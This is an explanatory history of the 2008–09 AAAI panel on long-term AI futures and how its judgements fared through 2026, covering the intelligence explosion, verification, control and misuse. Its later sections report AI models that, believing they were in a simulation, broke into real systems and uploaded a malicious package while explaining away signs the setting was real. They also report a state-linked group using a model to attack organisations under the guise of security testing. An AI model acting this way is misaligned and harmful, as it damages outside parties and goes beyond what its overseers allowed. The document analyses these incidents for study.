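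Some panelists also asked for a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. Suppose the first machine has a capability score of 100 and each machine designs its successor. If every redesign adds 50 per cent, the score passes 5,700 after ten rounds. If the first redesign adds 50 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the score never reaches 200. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good supposed, but only the first case looks like an explosion, and even that would be gradual if each round took twenty years. "Overall skepticism" about an explosion could therefore mean doubt that machines will ever design better machines, that the gains will keep up, or that the rounds will be quick, and each doubt would call for different evidence.

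### Disagreement about the risk

McAllester, who had chaired the group on control, thought self-improving AI was certain to come. He discussed it that July with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Second, an "AI chain reaction" would begin, in which a computer makes a better version of itself and the new version does the same. He would not commit to a date but said it could happen in the next couple of decades.

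Fortnow disagreed with McAllester because he believed that people have a self-awareness and a power of reasoning beyond any machine, not because progress was slow. He thought McAllester was assuming that humans are just fancy computers. Several readers asked Fortnow to state his view more exactly, and he gave no example in the post of a task no machine could ever do. Even if he was right about self-awareness, Good's argument requires only that machines be better than people at designing machines.

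One reader could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position. Another emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had begun to explain why the scientists were comfortable, as the interim report had recommended. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about. Horvitz's views were less settled than the interim report might suggest. In a radio interview, he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist leading to something that takes over the world to a kite evolving into a 747. But he declined to call the Singularity ridiculous and admitted to mixed feelings.

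The chairs may still have reported the balance of opinion accurately, since a panel can be sceptical overall and include dissenters. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list differences of opinion within AI about loss of control among the matters the panel had raised. Those differences hardly appear in the interim report, and its readers could not have known that a leading dissenter had chaired the discussion of control.

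The New York Times gave readers nearly the opposite impression. Its headline said scientists worried that machines would outsmart people, and its second paragraph called the researchers "impressed and alarmed". Further down, however, Markoff reported that they generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and thought that a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, was a long way off. The article and the interim report therefore agree fairly well on what the panel believed about superintelligence, but the headline emphasised a worry that most of the panel did not share. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* at first concluded from the article that the meeting had dealt mainly with near-term matters and sounded rather dull. Two weeks later, the same blogger read AAAI's terms of reference and was impressed by how seriously AAAI was taking the subject.

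Critics of the interim report objected mostly to its reassuring tone. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) argued that human minds have a physical basis, that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible, and that machines much more intelligent than people would therefore probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. The first two claims give reason to think such machines are possible, but not that they will arrive that soon. Hibbard was closer to the panel on control than his title suggests. He allowed that people might not lose control of the machines, and worried more about the effects of how their owners would use them, from mass unemployment to robot armies that keep dictators in power.

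In 2012 the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report, as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with replies by Vinge and the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel. Arel attributed the panel's scepticism to the field's disappointment at having waited so long for a breakthrough. He thought one might come in the not so distant future, perhaps inspired by neuroscience. As an example of what neuroscience had already inspired, he gave "deep machine learning", which processes information in layers somewhat as the brain's cortex does. He wanted researchers to start by assuming that human-level machines are plausible, and to ask how long people would be able to control them and how to keep them from hostile users. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove a historic mistake. His argument is more about precaution than prediction, so it has some force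 even if the panel had the odds about right. The panel had not dismissed all of Arel's concerns, though, since it had asked for research on verification and malicious use.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers", which it defines as people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. It quotes the panel's interim report but stops just before the sentence that calls for research on verifying behaviour. The panel also had a group devoted to nearer-term dangers, so it does not fit that definition.

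### Nearer dangers

Tambe's group had begun with the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report describes the group's subject as "shorter-term challenges" and contains no timetable. Several of the group's recommendations resemble Horvitz's own research. The group wanted more work on using AI to protect privacy, as his team had tried to do with drivers' GPS records. It also wanted machines that work alongside people and pass control back and forth smoothly, the problem Horvitz and Paek had studied in telephone calls. Such machines would have to explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are, so that a person could take over halfway through a task.

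Vinge endorsed this part of the interim report. In his 2012 reply, he called better software and hardware for collaboration the most important measure for a good outcome, along with continuing to discuss the issues. He did not mention the panel's scepticism about the Singularity, and he was much calmer than Arel. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" about it, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. People could therefore share the goal of collaboration without first agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

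The group's most specific warning concerned crime. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had yet used AI for such purposes. But they could imagine viruses and other malicious software that learn about a person or an organisation from many sources over a long period, then secretly do damage. They recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The group presumably found this threat easier to foresee than an intelligence explosion, since malicious software already existed and needed only better methods. Markoff's article adds two examples from the scientists' discussions, a speech synthesiser that passes for a human being and programs that mine smartphones for personal information.

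Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and believed that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a Sun Microsystems co-founder unnerved by the prospect of superintelligent machines, were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, in particular about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". The only change he described in any detail was about privacy, though the article's headline could easily give the impression that he had come to fear superintelligence.

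The chairs gave much less attention to employment. The New York Times reported that the scientists saw a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and mentioned self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots. The terms of reference had included economic effects, but the interim report does not discuss jobs and gives no reason for the omission.

### Liability and simulated feeling

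Waltz's group considered machines that might one day make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, in medicine or in the targeting of weapons. It asked who should pay when such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. The address helps to explain why this is hard. Negligence law usually depends on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and a machine in an open world will sometimes fail in ways that its designers could not have listed. Suppose a program recommends the wrong treatment for a patient whose condition is missing from its model. The manufacturer can say it never claimed that the program covered the condition, the hospital can say it followed the instructions, and the doctor can say the program's output showed no uncertainty. The interim report raises but doesn't answer the question of whether existing law can deal with such cases.

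The group also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated one, an animated face that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, it replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The New York Times reported that a physician praised the idea afterwards and told Horvitz, "I have no time for that." The mother may get some comfort that a busy doctor would not have given her, but a hospital with such a machine also has less reason to give its doctors time for sympathy.

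The group recommended more research on these questions and the involvement of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. Wallach and Allen had similarly complained that the panel itself did not include enough experts from fields like these.

### The missing final report

The panel seems never to have issued a final report. The New York Times expected one later in 2009. The interim report of that August describes the final one as not yet issued, and the abstract of the 2012 reprint repeats the sentence unchanged. Grosz's slides and *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* both refer readers to AAAI's web page for the findings. In 2026 that page still offers only the chairs' interim report, the slides of the Pasadena session and a reference to the newspaper article. The fullest published account of what the 25 researchers concluded is therefore a summary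 of a few pages by two of them. The panel had recommended explaining to the public why it was comfortable, but it apparently never published that explanation.

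## From 2010 to 2026: how the panel's judgements and the research programme fared

About five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, wrote slides for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He described the mood in 2009 as favouring careful study without urgent action. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think that progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear.

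Researchers had spent fifty years developing methods for planning, search and decision-making while assuming that something would supply a description of the scene. Pasula and colleagues had assumed this for their block-stacking agent, and Selman remarked that even Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once neural networks could turn images and sound into usable descriptions, the older methods could take these as input, so one advance could speed up many parts of the field at once.

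Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had moved on to other methods before computers and datasets were large enough to make neural networks work. A field can look slow for decades, as AI did in 2009, because it lacks one component. Grosz lists technical surprises such as "deep learning" among the panel's findings, but she was speaking years later and may have added the example in hindsight.

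More researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they disagreed on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars needed the same kind of autonomy as drones. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate module that monitors them as they run.

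### From one panel to a hundred-year study

Early in 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study of AI's effects on people and society, and Stanford accepted that June. In his founding memo, Horvitz traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) to the 2008–2009 panel, which had too many questions to settle at once. A standing committee recruits a new panel of experts every five years, which makes it possible to check old forecasts.

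The memo lists 18 topics, one of them the loss of control of AI systems. The interim report had offered reassurance on this, but Horvitz now asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He still thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would matter more than the concerns some people had voiced. He returned to the theme of his 2008 address under "safety and autonomy", where he asked whether a system could recognise when it lacks the knowledge to act, and turn to people for help.

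People who took the long-term risk more seriously also built on the panel's work. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) calls its agenda a natural continuation of such efforts. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on an earlier version. The paper quotes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its request for more research, and argues that the research is worthwhile even if the sceptics are probably right. It reasons that a non-negligible chance of trouble is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. It also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that experts can be badly wrong,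 but a fair test of expert dismissals would also count the many that turned out to be right.

Their account of verification makes the open-world problem precise. A proof that a system is safe has this form:

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

A system can do harm even if the proof is correct, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may leave out something people care about. In Russell and Norvig's textbook example of the second failure, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Horvitz had worried about the first failure in 2008. Russell and colleagues also cited his 1987 paper on reasoning with limited computing resources as relevant to making very capable systems predictable.

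The first AI100 panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), was closer in tone to the interim report. Peter Stone chaired the panel, and five of its 17 members, including Stone, had served on the 2008–2009 panel. The AI100 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future, and described AI as a set of specialised tools, each needing years of focused research. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon.

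The third AI100 panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported on 10 November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that general-purpose AI tools had by then gone from speculation to "an everyday reality, used by millions of people". The 2016 panel had therefore missed the most important technical change of the following decade, though its narrower claim that there was no *imminent* threat was reasonable at the time. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the new panel's 12 main points, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people had predicted the present state of AI even five years earlier.

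### AAAI asks its members

AAAI held another presidential panel in 2024–2025. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president, invited 24 experienced researchers, and seven people from the 2008–2009 panel took part, including Horvitz, Selman and Tambe. The panel's report, *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), has 17 chapters and is much fuller than the interim report of 2009. Rossi also surveyed the AAAI community, which the earlier panel had apparently not done. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

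The survey's best-known result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The respondents were mostly academic volunteers, at a time when companies were building the leading systems. They could also skip topics, and only a little over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning.

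The forecast about scaling has become hard to score because developers changed what they were scaling. The AI100 panel of 2026 credited larger models and datasets with most of the progress since 2021. But it thought that approach was running short of data and affordable computing power, and that the most advanced work was moving towards giving models more time to reason. Most of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, like the logic programs of early AI. That now looks doubtful, because systems built around neural networks have since advanced very quickly in mathematics, which the 2026 panel counted among the fields AI is already transforming.

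Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the chapter on ethics and safety, wrote that AI had gone through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, so the field learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers. This explanation also fits the tone of the 2009 interim report. By 2025, they wrote, some of the speculation was no longer futuristic. Developers could already guide a model's behaviour with instructions in plain English, an idea most researchers would have laughed at five years before. But Conitzer and Russell called existing methods of alignment (getting a system to do what people really want) extremely brittle.

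The 2009 panel asked for better ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems. The 2025 survey suggests that the need then grew faster than the methods. In that survey, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research, and 40 per cent, the largest group, named the lack of suitable methods as the main obstacle. In the chapter on evaluation, Karen Myers explained that AI systems are too general to test exhaustively and that some keep changing after release.

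### Looking for unknown unknowns

Horvitz kept working on the technical problem he raised in the address. With Himabindu Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar and Rich Caruana, he published *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), about mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. Their example is an image classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats, which may label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The confidence scores can't reveal the mistake, so a person has to check some of the classifier's answers, and it is difficult to choose which ones.

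The team's method first groups the confident answers by their features and confidence scores. It then checks a few answers from each group and more from groups where it has found errors, while still sampling the others. Suppose 30 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong, and 25 of those are in one group of 100. Checking 100 answers at random would find about three errors, while checking that group would find 25. The method did well on text and image data in which the team had created such biases, but it depends on errors clustering and on having a person who knows the right answers.

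A related paper, *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Ramya Ramakrishnan, Horvitz and others, studies agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. If a simulator for self-driving cars contains no ambulances, a car trained in it never learns to make way for one. The car treats an ambulance like any other vehicle, so one state in its model covers two real situations that call for different actions. The team used corrections and demonstrations from a more knowledgeable source to predict where such blind spots lie, so that the agent could ask for help there and act alone elsewhere. They tested this in simple video games.

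Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2008–2009 panel, devoted his 2016 AAAI presidential address to the same problem. It was published in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished "known unknowns", which a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its model leaves out. To handle unknown unknowns, he suggested enlarging the model, learning what causes what, using a portfolio of different models, and watching for anomalies. The announcement of a later Horvitz talk, ACM's *AI, People, and the Open World with Eric Horvitz*, also lists portfolios and simulated experience among the approaches to robustness.

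The 2008 address offered no way to measure how well a system copes with the unexpected. DARPA tried to supply one with SAIL-ON, a programme it announced in 2019. One group of researchers changed the rules or physics of a test environment and kept the changes secret from the groups building the agents. The programme's manager, Ted Senator, compared this to changing the rules of chess in the middle of a game.

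As part of the programme, Shiwali Mohan and colleagues built an agent called HYDRA and tested it on games including a version of Angry Birds. HYDRA predicts the results of its actions and compares them with what it observes. If the difference is too large, it searches for a change to its model, such as stronger gravity, that would explain it. Sandstorm, the robot car that spun its wheels on a bank of earth, could neither detect such a mismatch nor search for an explanation. However, HYDRA searches only among the kinds of change that its designers have listed, so it can discover that gravity has doubled but cannot invent the concept of wind.

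Language models have a far broader vocabulary than any of these systems, so a missing concept is less often the problem, but they may still fail to recognise a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no proper answer because they were underspecified, rested on a false premise or asked about something nobody knows. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

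Chenrui Fan and colleagues, in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems and found that reasoning models wrote much longer answers than they did to complete problems, while models without reasoning training often pointed out the gap quickly. Many of the reasoning models wrote early on that something might be missing, but carried on anyway. By the standard of Horvitz's expected value of computation, they should have stopped and asked for the missing fact, because more thinking could not supply it. Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are better evidence about a weakness in how developers trained reasoning models in early 2025 than about the models of late 2026.

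### Horvitz's later position

In May 2023 Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That spring he also told *Fortune* that he preferred more research, even faster research, to the six-month pause in AI development that another open letter demanded. The two positions are compatible if research on a system is the best way to learn how to control it, but less so if the research mainly makes the system more powerful.

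Horvitz's work on biological security follows the panel's advice to prepare before criminals act. In *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

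### Crime and espionage

The criminal uses of AI that the panel warned about were still hypothetical in 2009. By 2025 Conitzer and Russell could cite many kinds of misuse, including romance scams in which AI changes the swindler's face during a live video call. That November the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The attackers had disguised the attacks as legitimate security testing.

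The panel correctly anticipated the danger but was partly wrong about the form it would take. Horvitz and Selman had imagined software that patiently studies its victim before doing harm. The group in Anthropic's report mainly gained speed and labour, because one model could do work that would otherwise need a team of skilled people. The AI100 panel of 2026 named cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both from people who abuse AI and from powerful systems themselves.

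### Machines that help build machines

McAllester, who led the panel's discussion of control, had expected an "AI chain reaction" perhaps within a couple of decades. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Machines can clearly help design better machines, though people still direct the work. It is less clear whether the gains will continue, since each new generation also needs chips, electricity and data. No one has shown that the rounds of improvement will become short enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

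On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, several of the industry's most powerful executives called for a slowdown, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, which would directly limit how quickly models could help build their successors.

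Many of the warnings in 2026 came from people building the systems, whereas those in 2009 had come from outside AI. The builders know more about the technology than most outsiders did in 2009, but they also have commercial interests in how governments regulate it. Their letter is evidence that they take rapid self-improvement seriously, but it is far from proof that such improvement has begun.

### A simulation that was real

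*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) was the broadest expert assessment of the year, with more than 100 contributors. According to Computer Weekly, it found that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how that might change. The report appeared in February, before a series of incidents that summer.

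Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems. The testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

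The models' mistake resembles closed-world reasoning, although this comparison is an interpretation and not part of Anthropic's assessment. The testers' description mentioned no real victims, and the models treated it as complete. In Russell and colleagues' terms, φ was the false assumption that everything within reach was simulated. A program using the closed-world assumption would at least have changed its conclusion if someone had entered the missing fact, whereas the models already had some of the missing facts and explained them away.

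An invented calculation shows how little doubt should have been enough to stop them. Let completing the exercise be worth 1 if the target is simulated, and let attacking a real one cost 500. If *p* is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 500

which is negative as soon as *p* exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A model that was 95 per cent sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped and asked. Horvitz had put this ability on his list in 2014, and his work on blind spots was an attempt to build it.

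The testers also made a mistake by giving the models a false description and a real connection. Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins without any change to the models. But the people an agent works for in the open world will sometimes give it wrong information, and it needs to notice when the evidence contradicts them. The break-ins harmed outsiders, but on a far smaller scale than the loss of control that the 2009 panel had considered unlikely. That loss of control and a runaway intelligence explosion both remained fears in late 2026.
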